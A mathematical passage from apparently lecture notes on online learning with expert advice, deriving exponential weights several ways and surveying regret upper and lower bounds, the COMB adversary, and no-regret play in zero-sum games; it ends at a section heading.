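The proof in the last section shows that exponential weights keep up with the best expert, but not why anyone would choose an exponential. The same rule can be derived by penalizing concentrated bets, by applying Bayes' rule, or by adding random noise to the experts' scores. The penalty argument also gives a more general regret bound, in which $\ln N$ is a special case.

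### Past loss plus an entropy penalty

Follow-the-leader plays the mixed strategy $p$ with the smallest past loss $p \cdot L$, where $L(i)$ is expert $i$'s total so far. That minimum puts all the weight on the leader. To stop the jumping, charge the learner for moving away from a starting distribution $\pi$. The charge is the *relative entropy*, or KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_i p(i) \ln \frac{p(i)}{\pi(i)} ,$$

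which is zero when $p = \pi$ and positive otherwise. The learner now minimizes $p \cdot L + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)/\eta$, a method called *follow-the-regularized-leader*.

To solve this, let $Z = \sum_i \pi(i) e^{-\eta L(i)}$ and $p^*(i) = \pi(i) e^{-\eta L(i)}/Z$. Taking logarithms gives $\eta L(i) = \ln \pi(i) - \ln p^*(i) - \ln Z$, and substituting this for $L$ yields

$$p \cdot L + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)}{\eta} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)}{\eta} - \frac{\ln Z}{\eta} .$$

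Only the first term on the right depends on $p$, and it is smallest at $p = p^*$, the exponential weights distribution with starting weights $\pi$. When $\pi$ is uniform, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$ equals $\ln N$ minus the entropy of $p$, which measures how widely the learner spreads its bets. So the learner accepts up to $1/\eta$ of extra past loss for each additional unit of entropy.

*Mirror descent* instead penalizes divergence from the previous round's distribution, minimizing $p \cdot \ell_t + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t)/\eta$. As van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018) note in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, the two methods produce the same distributions while $\eta$ stays constant but differ when it changes. Follow-the-regularized-leader applies the current rate to all past losses, while mirror descent keeps each loss at the rate used when it arrived.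 When the rate decreases, the regret bound for mirror descent contains the largest divergence between the comparison strategy and the algorithm's distribution in any round, which can be large if a good expert's weight was once tiny.

Using squared Euclidean distance as the penalty instead of relative entropy gives gradient descent, with a regret bound of order $\sqrt{NT}$. In Chewi's (2026) derivation in *Lectures on Optimization*, the entropy bound involves only the largest loss in a round, while the Euclidean bound involves the sum of the squares of all $N$ losses. Van der Hoeven and colleagues show that gradient descent is itself a case of exponential weights in which the experts are all the points in space, the starting distribution is Gaussian, and the learner plays the weighted average of the points.

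### Bayes' rule

Suppose each expert assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome (*logarithmic loss*). With $\eta = 1$, the factor $e^{-\text{loss}}$ equals that probability. An expert's weight is therefore its starting weight times the probability it assigned to the whole sequence of outcomes, and dividing by the partition function gives its posterior probability under Bayes' rule.

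Suppose the learner forecasts with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The probability it gives to the outcome in round $t$ is $W_{t+1}/W_t$, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence is the product of these ratios. With a uniform start, that product is the plain average of the $N$ experts' probabilities for the sequence. An average of $N$ nonnegative numbers is at least $1/N$ of the largest. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most $\ln N$. With 1,000 experts, this bound is about 6.9 for any number of rounds.

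The term $\eta T/8$ has disappeared because the learner's loss now equals the mix loss in every round. This requires the learner to issue the averaged forecast, and drawing one forecaster at random would do worse. The bound holds even if no forecaster is right and the outcomes are not random, although people usually justify Bayes' rule by assuming that one of the hypotheses is true.

For other losses, statisticians sometimes call exponential weights "generalized Bayes", as *Non-exponentially weighted aggregation* (2020) mentions. In this interpretation, $\eta$ sets how much evidence one unit of loss provides. The best rate for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds is about 0.074, so one unit more loss for one of two experts shifts the odds between them by only 8%.

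The Bayesian version also works with infinitely many experts. For example, the experts for a sequence of zeros and ones can be all the constant forecasts between 0 and 1. With a suitable starting distribution, the learner's forecast probability of a one in round $t$ is the number of ones so far plus ½, divided by $t$. The learner's regret against the best constant forecast after $T$ rounds is at most $\ln(2\sqrt T)$, which is 5.3 for 10,000 rounds.

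### Noise added to the scores

Hannan's strategy adds random noise to each expert's total loss $L(i)$ and picks the expert with the smallest result. Arora and colleagues credit Adam Kalai with observing that one kind of noise reproduces Hedge exactly. For each expert $i$, this version draws $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets $G_i = -\ln\ln(1/u_i)$, which has the *Gumbel* distribution. It then picks the expert with the smallest $L(i) - G_i/\eta$.

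To see why this works, take exponentials. The pick is the expert with the smallest value of $\ln(1/u_i)/w_i$, where $w_i = e^{-\eta L(i)}$ is its usual weight. That quantity behaves like the time until an alarm clock rings, if the clock rings at random at rate $w_i$. Clock $j$ rings at time $x$ with density $w_j e^{-w_j x}$, and clock $i$ is still silent then with probability $e^{-w_i x}$. Hence

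$$\Pr[j \text{ rings first}] = \int_0^\infty w_j\, e^{-x \sum_i w_i}\, dx = \frac{w_j}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

The noise has a standard deviation of about $1.28/\eta$, or 17 units of loss at a learning rate of $\eta = 0.074$, so an expert 17 units behind the leader still has a fair chance of being chosen.

This derivation also gives another explanation for the logarithm. The largest of $N$ independent Gumbel variables is again a Gumbel variable, shifted up by $\ln N$. Together, $N-1$ equally bad experts are therefore as likely to be chosen as a single bad expert with a head start of $\ln(N-1)/\eta$ units of loss. In the earlier example of one perfect expert among 1,000, that head start is 93, which is also the number of rounds the learner needed to find the perfect expert.

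Here the learner computes only a minimum, never the partition function, which is why noise works well with a best-response oracle, as a later section explains. The learner can also draw the noise once and reuse it every round. Each round's probabilities are the same as with fresh noise, so the expected loss against an oblivious opponent doesn't change. But an adaptive opponent can gradually work out the fixed noise from the learner's picks and then predict later ones, so against such an opponent the learner should draw new noise every round.

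### What the starting distribution costs

The entropy calculation gives the general regret bound almost for free. Start the weights at $\pi$, so that they add up to 1. After $T$ rounds, the calculation shows that $-\ln W_{T+1}/\eta$ is the minimum of $p \cdot L_T + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)/\eta$ over all $p$. It is therefore no larger than the value at any particular mixture $u$. Hoeffding's lemma does not depend on the starting weights, and it gives $-\ln W_{T+1}/\eta \ge \hat L - \eta T/8$ as before. Together,

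$$\hat L - u \cdot L_T \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\pi)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) states the bound in this form for a general set of predictors and notes its similarity to PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a randomized predictor does on new data than on its training data. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) gives a method for deriving bounds of the PAC-Bayes type from regret bounds.

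In one proof, Arora and colleagues treat $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p_t)$ as the distance from $p_t$ to $u$. When the learner loses $d$ more than $u$ in a round, the exponential rule reduces this distance by at least $\eta d - \eta^2/8$. The distance starts at $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\pi)$ and cannot fall below zero, so the learner cannot keep losing much more than $u$.

If $\pi$ is uniform and $u$ is a single expert, the divergence is $\ln N$, the largest value possible for a uniform $\pi$. The $\ln N$ in the regret bound therefore comes from starting with uniform weights. If $u$ is spread evenly over the best fraction $q$ of the experts, the divergence is only $\ln(1/q)$. This gives the earlier result for several good experts in a form that does not contain $N$.

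Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, depends on this. The experts are the training examples, and an example loses 1 when the round's weak classifier labels it correctly, so the weight moves to the hard examples. If every weak classifier is right on at least $1/2 + \gamma$ of the current weight, the learner loses at least $(1/2+\gamma)T$ over $T$ rounds. If a majority vote of the classifiers gets an example wrong, at most half of them labelled it correctly, so that example lost at most $T/2$. The regret against an even mixture of the examples the vote gets wrong is therefore at least $\gamma T$. If those examples make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, the bound with $\eta = 4\gamma$ gives $T \le \ln(1/\varepsilon)/(2\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, 231 rounds bring the error below 1%, however many examples there are. Arora and colleagues use the same argument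 with the linear factor and get a constant four times as large.

When there are infinitely many experts, $q$ is the share of the starting distribution on the good ones. Suppose the experts are all the numbers from 0 to 1, the starting distribution is uniform, and two experts' losses in a round never differ by more than the distance between them. The experts within $1/T$ of the best one have a starting share of at least $1/T$, and each loses at most 1 more than the best over all $T$ rounds. Regret against the best number is then at most $\sqrt{T \ln T/2} + 1$, or about 216 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 186 for a list of 1,000 unrelated experts. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) uses the same method with whole functions as experts. Its comparison mixture is the starting distribution restricted to a ball around the true function, and the penalty is minus the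 logarithm of that ball's starting share.

### When the good fraction is unknown

A learner that knew $q$ would use the rate $\sqrt{8 \ln(1/q)/T}$. If the learner instead tunes the rate for the single best expert, the term $\eta T/8$ is already half of the regret bound against that expert. With a million experts and 10,000 rounds, this rate gives a bound of 138 against the best half of the experts, while the rate for $q = 1/2$ gives 59.

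Tracking problems, where each expert is a possible path of a moving object, motivated Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu's *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm* (2009). Neighbouring paths have nearly the same losses, so a finer grid adds experts without adding much information. To test the effect, they made increasing numbers of copies of 126 distinct experts and played 32,768 rounds. A version of Hedge that sets its learning rate from $N$ did worse as the number of copies grew, except when only one of the distinct experts was good, because the larger rate then helped. The regret of their algorithm, *NormalHedge*, did not change.

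NormalHedge has no learning rate. Let $R_i$ be the learner's regret towards expert $i$, and $[R_i]_+$ the same number with negative values replaced by zero. The weight of expert $i$ is proportional to

$$[R_i]_+ \, e^{[R_i]_+^2/2c} ,$$

where the learner resets $c$ after each round so that the average of $e^{[R_i]_+^2/2c}$ over all experts equals $e$. An expert that has lost at least as much as the learner gets no weight. For long games, the regret against the best fraction $q$ is at most about $\sqrt{3T(1 + \ln(1/q))}$, for every $q$ at once.

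The bell-curve shape comes from averaging over learning rates instead of choosing one. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* shows that averaging exponential weights evenly over all rates gives a slight variant of NormalHedge. Other algorithms learn the rate explicitly. Van der Hoeven and colleagues show that Squint, a 2015 algorithm by Koolen and van Erven, is exponential weights run on pairs of an expert and a learning rate. AdaNormalHedge, from *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015), works with any starting distribution. In *Minimax Optimal Quantile and Semi-Adversarial Regret via Root-Logarithmic Regularizers* (2021), Negrea, Campolongo and colleagues replace the entropy penalty with another function and get a bound that holds for every fraction at once, even with uncountably many experts. They conjecture that Hedge itself cannot do this.

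These guarantees have larger constants, which outweigh the gain when $N$ is moderate. Without its lower-order terms, NormalHedge's bound against the best half of the experts over 10,000 rounds is 225, which is worse than the badly tuned Hedge's 138. NormalHedge's bound becomes smaller only beyond about $10^{17}$ experts, but such numbers are ordinary when each expert is a path through a network.

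### Powers in place of exponentials

The rule from the last section that weights experts by a power of regret also ignores those with negative regret. Its family is called *polynomial weights*, and the weights are proportional to $[R_i]_+^{\,p-1}$ for a fixed $p$. The case $p = 2$, with weights proportional to positive regret, is *regret matching*. Its analysis takes a few lines. Let $r_i$ be the change in $R_i$ in one round. The sum of $[R_i]_+^2$ grows by at most

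$$2\sum_i [R_i]_+ r_i + \sum_i r_i^2 .$$

The first sum is zero, because the learner's loss is the average of the experts' losses with weights proportional to $[R_i]_+$. The second is at most $N$. After $T$ rounds the sum of squares is at most $NT$, so no single regret exceeds $\sqrt{NT}$.

For any $p \ge 2$, the bound is $\sqrt{(p-1)N^{2/p}\,T}$. The factor $N^{2/p}$ arises because the proof bounds a sum over all experts, although only the largest regret matters. A higher power brings the sum closer to its largest term.

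| Rule | Bound, $N = 1{,}000$, $T = 10{,}000$ | Bound, $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, $T = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regret matching ($p = 2$) | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| $p = 4$ | 974 | 5,477 |
| $p = 2\ln N$ | 590 | 851 |
| Exponential weights | 186 | 263 |

With a million experts, the bound for regret matching is ten times the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. But the rule has no parameter to set, and multiplying all the losses by a constant does not change its probabilities. It can also learn much faster than its bound suggests. In the example of one perfect expert among 1,000, regret matching puts all its weight on that expert after one round and loses 0.999 in total, compared with about 93 for exponential weights.

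## How close the regret bound is to the best possible

The regret of multiplicative weights is at most $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$. Other learners can improve on this guarantee only to a limited extent, because an opponent who sets the losses by tossing coins makes every learner do badly compared with the best fixed strategy.

### Random losses

Suppose a separate fair coin decides whether each expert loses 0 or 1 in each round. The past then tells the learner nothing about the next round, so whatever it does, it expects to lose ½ per round and $T/2$ in total. Each expert also expects to lose $T/2$, but with a standard deviation of $\sqrt T/2$, and regret compares the learner with the luckiest of the $N$. For long games the totals follow a bell curve, and the largest of $N$ independent draws from a standard bell curve is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ when $N$ is large. The luckiest expert therefore loses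 about

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{\sqrt T}{2}\sqrt{2 \ln N} \;=\; \frac T2 - \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} .$$

Averaged over random sequences, the learner's expected regret equals the upper bound for multiplicative weights. Every learner therefore has at least one fixed sequence on which its regret is at least that large, so even an oblivious opponent, who chooses the sequence in advance, can force this much regret. When $N$ and $T$ are both large, no learner can improve on the bound, even in its constant. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls such a close match between upper and lower bounds extremely rare.

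The match is only approximate at ordinary sizes. Over 10,000 rounds, the luckiest of 1,000 experts beats the average by about 162, compared with a bound of 186. For a million experts the figures are 243 and 263, and for ten experts they are 77 and 107. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (Orabona and Pál, 2015) proves a lower bound for finite $N$ and $T$ that has the right constant in the limit. But its explicit formula is loose and gives a negative value for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds.

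### An opponent built for multiplicative weights

When there are few experts, coin-flip losses leave a gap between the lower and upper bounds on regret. But Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, give a simple loss sequence that forces multiplicative weights to reach its upper bound with any even number of experts. The opponent splits the experts into two equal groups that take turns losing for most of the game. In the last $T^{3/4}$ rounds, one expert loses nothing and all the others lose 1 per round.

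In the first phase, the teams are level before every odd round, and the learner loses ½ in that round. The team that just won then has slightly more than half of the weight, about $½ + \eta/4$, and it loses the next round. Over the two rounds the learner loses about $1 + \eta/4$, while every expert loses exactly 1, so the regret from this phase builds up to nearly $\eta T/8$. In the second phase, the learner searches for one good expert, which adds $\ln N/\eta$ to the regret. A single sequence therefore produces both terms of the upper bound.

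With 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and the best learning rate, the first phase produces a regret of about 84 and the second about 93. The total of 177 is 95% of the upper bound. The upper bound was 2.35 times the best earlier lower bound for the method. For odd $N$ the teams can't be the same size, so the lower bound is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - 1/N^2}$, which is 0.94 for three experts.

Lowering the learning rate does not help a learner who knows $T$, because the same sequence gives at least as much regret. Raising it towards the end might help, because the learner could find the good expert faster in the last phase. If the rate can change arbitrarily, the opponent starts the second phase at a random moment. Gravin and colleagues prove that the regret is then at least two-thirds of $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$, even if the learner draws its rates at random. So no schedule of learning rates can reduce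 the worst case by more than a third.

### Two experts

Thomas Cover found the exact optimum for two experts in 1965. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, give a short derivation. The best opponent tosses one coin per round to decide which expert loses, instead of a coin for each expert, because a round in which both or neither lose does nothing to separate them. The gap between the two totals is then a random walk that moves by 1 every round, and regret is half its expected distance from zero:

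$$R_T \approx \sqrt{\frac{T}{2\pi}} .$$

Over 10,000 rounds this is 39.9, while multiplicative weights can be made to lose 58.9 more than the best expert.

The optimal learner follows each expert with a probability equal to that expert's chance of finishing in the lead if coin tosses decided the rest of the game. Suppose one expert is 10 ahead. The trailing expert has a 42% chance of finishing first with 2,500 rounds left, and about 16% with 100 rounds left. Multiplicative weights, tuned for 10,000 rounds, follows the trailing expert with probability 44% in both cases, because its probabilities depend on the scores but not on the time remaining. Gravin and colleagues prove that the optimal learner is not a multiplicative weights rule, nor any mixture of such rules.

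Much of the exact work concerns a version of the game that stops after each round with some probability $\delta$, whatever has happened before. Both sides know $\delta$ but not when the game will end, and it lasts about $1/\delta$ rounds on average. The expected time remaining is always the same, so the best strategies depend only on the scores. If one of two experts is $d$ behind the other, the optimal learner follows it with probability about $½(1 - \sqrt{2\delta})^d$.

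The optimal regret in this game is about $0.354/\sqrt\delta$, or 35.4 for an average length of 10,000 rounds. Multiplicative weights with the best fixed rate has a regret of $0.391/\sqrt\delta$, only 11% more. In this game, the optimal learner's probabilities don't depend on the time either, which probably explains why the two regrets are so much closer.

### Three experts and the COMB strategy

To solve the random-stopping game for three experts, Gravin and colleagues first show that the best opponent can give every expert the same expected loss in each round. The learner's choices then don't affect its expected regret, which is the expected gap between the average expert's total loss and the best expert's. When one expert leads alone, its expected loss in the next round equals the average, so the expected gap does not change. When two experts tie for the lead and exactly one of them incurs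 a loss, the best total stays the same while the average rises, so the gap grows. The opponent therefore tries to produce as many ties for first place as possible.

The *COMB* strategy is designed to do this. In each round, the opponent ranks the experts by their totals so far and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experts in odd-numbered places lose the round, and on tails, those in even-numbered places do. Exactly one of the top two experts therefore loses each round, so the gap between them always changes.

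With three experts, the optimal regret for small $\delta$ is $\frac23 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\delta}}$. Gravin and colleagues proved this using an opponent slightly different from COMB, who usually sets the leader against the other two, and showed that COMB does equally well in the limit. For four experts, they calculated that COMB gives a regret of $\frac{\pi}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\delta}}$. They conjectured that COMB is optimal in the limit for any number of experts.

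The table gives the optimal regret, to leading order, where it is known exactly. The last column gives the bound for multiplicative weights, which is the same formula in both versions of the game.

| Experts | Optimal regret, exactly 10,000 rounds | Optimal regret, random stopping, 10,000 rounds on average | Bound for multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 58.9 |
| 3 | 53.2 | 47.1 | 74.1 |
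| 4 | 62.7 | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 69.2 | 61.3 | 89.7 |

### What happens from five experts on

Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang proved the conjecture for four experts. Chase's *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy* reported strong computer evidence against it for five. Proofs that it fails for five followed in September and October 2026, from work on a differential equation that Drenska and Kohn derived for the game.

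Let $x_i$ be the learner's regret towards expert $i$ so far, multiplied by $\sqrt\delta$, and let $u(x)$ be the expected final regret on the same scale when both sides play optimally. As $\delta$ goes to zero, $u$ satisfies

$$u(x) - \frac12 \max_{v \in \{0,1\}^N} v^{\top} D^2 u(x)\, v = \max_i x_i ,$$

where $D^2u$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The vector $v$ divides the experts into two groups, and a fair coin decides which group loses. The coin moves the scores equally far in either direction, so the opponent gains only from the curvature of $u$, and its best split is the one along which $u$ curves most. The learner's best reply is to follow expert $i$ with probability $\partial u/\partial x_i$. Anyone who can solve the equation can therefore read off the best strategy for both sides.

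Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, solve the PDE for five experts. If we write a split in rank order, with 1 for one group and 0 for the other, COMB is 10101. The split that is optimal at every possible set of scores is 10100, which puts the first and third experts against the second, fourth and fifth. It differs from COMB only in which side the last-placed expert is on. COMB is optimal only when the top two experts are tied and the third and fourth are also tied.

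The proof compares 10100 with every other split. Calder and Drenska reduce the comparison to 21 inequalities in one variable, which a computer checks in exact arithmetic. *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos, 2026) independently finds an equivalent solution by a more probabilistic method, with the same optimal regret of $\frac{45\pi^2}{512\sqrt{2\delta}}$. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) shows that the same split is optimal when the number of rounds is fixed, and that the optimal regret is then larger by a factor of $2/\sqrt\pi$, or about 1.13.

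Calder and Drenska prove in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026) that, for six or more experts, no fixed split by rank is optimal at all scores.

1. If the lowest-ranked experts are very far behind, they hardly matter, and the game is almost the same as one without them. A split that is optimal for six or more experts must therefore also be optimal for the top five when the rest are dropped. The paper shows that 10100 is the only such split for five experts, apart from its mirror image 01011, so the longer split must begin with 10100.
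2. If one expert is far ahead of all the others, an optimal split can put at most one other expert on the leader's side. The third expert is already there, so every later digit must be 0.
3. That leaves 101000 and its longer versions. If one of these were optimal everywhere, $u$ would have to grow faster than the equation allows when three experts lead together and the rest are tied behind them.

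The result also rules out choosing among several splits at random with fixed probabilities. The best opponent's strategy must depend on the sizes of the gaps between experts as well as their order, and nobody has described it yet. ChatGPT and Claude assisted Calder and Drenska with the proofs, and the main results are also formalized in the proof assistant Lean.

The original conjecture was about a game that starts with all the experts tied, and COMB is optimal at that starting point in the differential equation. Showing that COMB is worse over a whole game requires following the scores as they move away from the tie. Calder and Drenska announce a separate paper that proves this for five or more experts.

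### The random-stopping game with many experts

For six experts, bounds that Calder and Drenska give put the optimal regret between 61.5 and 70.6 when the game lasts 10,000 rounds on average. For large $N$ they find the leading term exactly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln N}{8\delta}} .$$

The usual proof for multiplicative weights, with $T$ replaced by the average length $1/\delta$, gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{\ln N/(2\delta)}$. The true value is $\sqrt\pi/2$, or about 0.886, times this bound. With 1,000 experts and an average of 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186 and the true value is about 165.

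The difference arises because regret in a game of known length grows with the square root of the length, and the average of the square root is smaller than the square root of the average. For games that stop at random in this way, the average of the square root is $\sqrt\pi/2$ times the square root of the average. An opponent who doesn't know when the game will end can do no better than one who does, so the average regret over games of known length is an upper limit on the regret in the random-stopping game. A random opponent that Kobzar, Kohn and Wang had analyzed earlier gives the matching lower limit.

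The averaging argument does not give the learner a strategy, but a recent algorithm by Cai and others, which Calder and Drenska cite, achieves the smaller value for large $N$. Without knowing when the game will end, it keeps the regret after every round $t$ to at most $\sqrt{t \ln N/2}$ times a factor that approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The decreasing learning rates compared earlier for unknown $T$ had bounds at least $\sqrt2$ times as large as the bound for known $T$. With very many experts, a learner can avoid nearly all of that increase.

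### Large sets with structure

The coin-flip argument needs a separate coin for each expert. If the experts are routes through a road network, two routes that share most of their roads have nearly the same loss, so the opponent can't set their losses independently. A learner's regret might then be much smaller than $\sqrt{T \ln N}$.

*On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* shows that the possible improvement is small. Each expert is a vector of $d$ zeros and ones, such as a list of which roads a route uses. The opponent sets a loss for every coordinate, and an expert loses the sum over the coordinates where it has a 1. The opponent must keep every expert's total for the round between $-1$ and 1. Hedge with one weight per vector has a regret of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$, and the paper proves that every learner, on every set of at least two vectors, has a worst-case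 regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \log N}{\log d}} .$$

No algorithm can therefore beat Hedge by more than a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$.

The proof uses coordinates that the opponent can treat independently. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, any set of $N$ zero-one vectors with $d$ coordinates has a group of $k$ coordinates, with $k$ at least of order $\log N/\log d$, on which all $2^k$ patterns of zeros and ones appear. Such a group is called *shattered*. The opponent divides the game into $k$ equal blocks of rounds, one for each coordinate in the group. In each round, a coin flip sets the loss of that block's coordinate to 1 or $-1$, and every other coordinate has zero loss.

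The learner's expected loss is zero. In hindsight, the best vector has a 1 exactly in the coordinates whose totals are negative. The set contains such a vector because every pattern on the $k$ coordinates appears in it. This vector gains at least $\sqrt{T/(8k)}$ per block on average, which adds up to at least $\sqrt{Tk/8}$.

For a set of $2^{250}$ vectors with 1,000 coordinates, the proof guarantees that $k$ is at least 20. Any learner can then be forced to have a regret of 158 over 10,000 rounds, while the bound for Hedge is about 1,860. The Hedge bound is about 12 times larger, but $\sqrt{\log_2 d}$ is only about 3, so most of the difference at this size comes from the constants.

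### Where Hedge is not optimal, and where it is

Hedge does incur the factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$ on some sets. Suppose the learner must choose exactly $m$ of $d$ items each round, with $m$ between $\log d$ and $\sqrt d$. The logarithm of the number of possible choices is of order $m \log(d/m)$, and Hedge has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T m \log(d/m)}$ at any fixed learning rate. The paper proves this using two opponents.

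If the learning rate is small, the opponent picks $m$ items and gives each a loss of $-1/m$ in every round. (The paper prints this loss as positive, but the argument needs it to be negative.) The best choice takes all $m$ items. Choices that include more than about 95% of these items are extremely rare, so Hedge needs on the order of $\sqrt{Tm\log(d/m)}$ rounds to move half of its weight to those choices. Its regret grows by at least a constant amount in each of those rounds.

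If the learning rate is large, the opponent gives only one item a nonzero loss. At the start, a fraction $m/d$ of the weight is on choices that include this item. The opponent sets its loss to $-1$ until about half of the weight is on those choices, then alternates between 1 and $-1$. Hedge shifts its weight in response to each loss just before the loss reverses, as it does against the alternating teams, and for rates up to 1 its regret increases by about $\eta/4$ every two rounds.

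A different algorithm has a regret of order only $\sqrt{T(m + \log(d/m))}$, and no learner can improve on that order. The algorithm is mirror descent on the probabilities of the individual items, with a penalty that combines the squares of these probabilities with an entropy term. The proof of the lower bound again uses two opponents. One uses the fact that any $m$ items are shattered, and the other divides the items into $d/m$ blocks and tosses coins as if each block were a single expert.

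The improvement may not appear at moderate sizes. For choosing 100 items out of 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, the paper's algorithm has a regret bound of about 4,340, which is worse than Hedge's bound of about 3,340. With $m = 100$ items chosen, the new bound is smaller only when there are more than roughly 650,000 items to choose from.

Hedge is optimal, up to a constant, for *multitask* problems, in which the learner faces several separate expert problems at once and picks one expert for each. Ten problems of 1,000 experts each have $10^{30}$ combinations, but the natural logarithm of that number is the sum of the ten problems' logarithms, about 69. The lower bound uses an opponent that works on one problem at a time, setting its experts' losses by coin tosses while the other problems have zero loss. The opponent gives each problem a share of the rounds proportional to the logarithm of its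 number of experts.

If $L$ is the sum of $\ln n$ over all the problems, where $n$ is the number of experts in each, then a problem with $n$ experts gets $T(\ln n)/L$ rounds and produces regret of order $(\ln n)\sqrt{T/L}$. Adding the regrets over all the problems gives a total of order $\sqrt{TL}$, the same order as the bound for Hedge.

Choosing routes in a network can be equally hard. For any $d$ and any $N$ between $2d$ and $2^d$, if the game is long enough, there is a network with at most $d$ links and $N$ routes on which every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$. Hedge achieves that order, and an equivalent form of mirror descent, covered in a later section, does so without storing a weight for every route.

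## What the guarantee gives in repeated games, and what it leaves out

The regret bound holds whatever the opponent does, so a player in a repeated game can run the method on the losses that the opponent's moves produce. When both players of a zero-sum game do this, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Let $M(i,j)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the amount the row player loses and the column player gains when they pick row $i$ and column $j$. If they play mixed strategies $x$ and $y$, the row player's expected loss is $x^\top M y$.

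Suppose the two players play $x_t$ and $y_t$ for $T$ rounds and each has average regret at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of their strategies, and let $\hat v$ be the row player's average loss.

1. Expected loss is linear in $y$, so a fixed row's average loss against $y_1, \dots, y_T$ equals its loss against $\bar y$. The row player's low regret therefore gives $\hat v \le \min_x x^\top M \bar y + \varepsilon$.
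2. The column player wants the loss to be large, and the same reasoning gives $\hat v \ge \max_y \bar x^\top M y - \varepsilon$.
3. Combining the two,

$$\max_y \bar x^\top M y \;\le\; \min_x x^\top M \bar y + 2\varepsilon .$$

If the players use $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the row player's loss $\bar x^\top M \bar y$ lies between these two quantities. By deviating alone, the column player cannot raise the loss above the left-hand side, and the row player cannot lower it below $\min_x x^\top M \bar y$. The gap between the two quantities is the sum of the players' average regrets, which is at most $2\varepsilon$. Neither player can gain more than this by deviating, so the averages form an equilibrium to within $2\varepsilon$.

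The same inequality proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. If the row player has to announce a mixed strategy first, the best loss it can guarantee is $\min_x \max_y x^\top M y$. If the column player announces first, the loss is $\max_y \min_x x^\top M y$, which cannot be larger, since moving second is never a disadvantage. The theorem states that the two are equal, and this common number is the *value* of the game. For the proof, $\min_x \max_y x^\top M y$ is at most $\max_y \bar x^\top M y$, and $\min_x x^\top M \bar y$ is at most $\max_y \min_x x^\top M y$. By the inequality, the losses under the two orders of play therefore differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and no-regret learners can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like. The argument isn't circular, because the proof of the regret bound uses no game theory.

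*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gives this proof with only one learner. The column player sees $x_t$ and plays the best reply to it each round, so it gains at least as much as any fixed column would have. Its regret is therefore zero or less, and the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ instead of $2\varepsilon$.

The bound $\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ guarantees an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ after $T = \ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. Two learners with 1,000 pure strategies each get within 0.01 of equilibrium after about 138,000 rounds, and with a million strategies each they need twice as many. One learner facing best replies needs about 34,500 rounds for 1,000 strategies. Arora and colleagues use the linear factor and obtain $4\ln N/\varepsilon^2$, which is eight times as many rounds but of the same order. When one learner faces best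 replies, only the learner's number of strategies affects the number of rounds, so the other side can have any number of columns, provided someone can find the best reply quickly.

Arora and colleagues also point out that if the column player always plays a best reply, the row player can keep the single $x_t$ that lost least instead of averaging, because no column does better against that strategy than the best reply did. The column player still needs its average, which contains at most $T$ different pure strategies. A later section uses this limit to solve games with few strategies.

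### Playing against a weak opponent

An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game and usually no more. Freund and Schapire give three reasons why computing one in advance may be impossible or unwise. The player may not know the matrix, the matrix may be too large for linear programming, and the opponent may not be trying to win. Using a no-regret learner in repeated play addresses the first and third problems. The learner needs to know only the losses of its own rows in each round, and its average loss exceeds the value by at most the average regret.

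Rock, paper, scissors shows the third case. If a tie counts as a loss of ½, the value of the game is ½, and the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move with equal probability has an expected loss of 500 over 1,000 rounds against any opponent. Suppose the opponent always plays rock. In each round, rock loses ½, paper loses 0 and scissors loses 1. Multiplicative weights with the best rate for 1,000 rounds, about 0.094, plays paper 90% of the time after 50 rounds, and its total expected loss is only about 12. Against a perfect opponent, the same learner would have an expected loss of at most 500 plus the regret bound of 23.

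### Averages converge, current strategies may not

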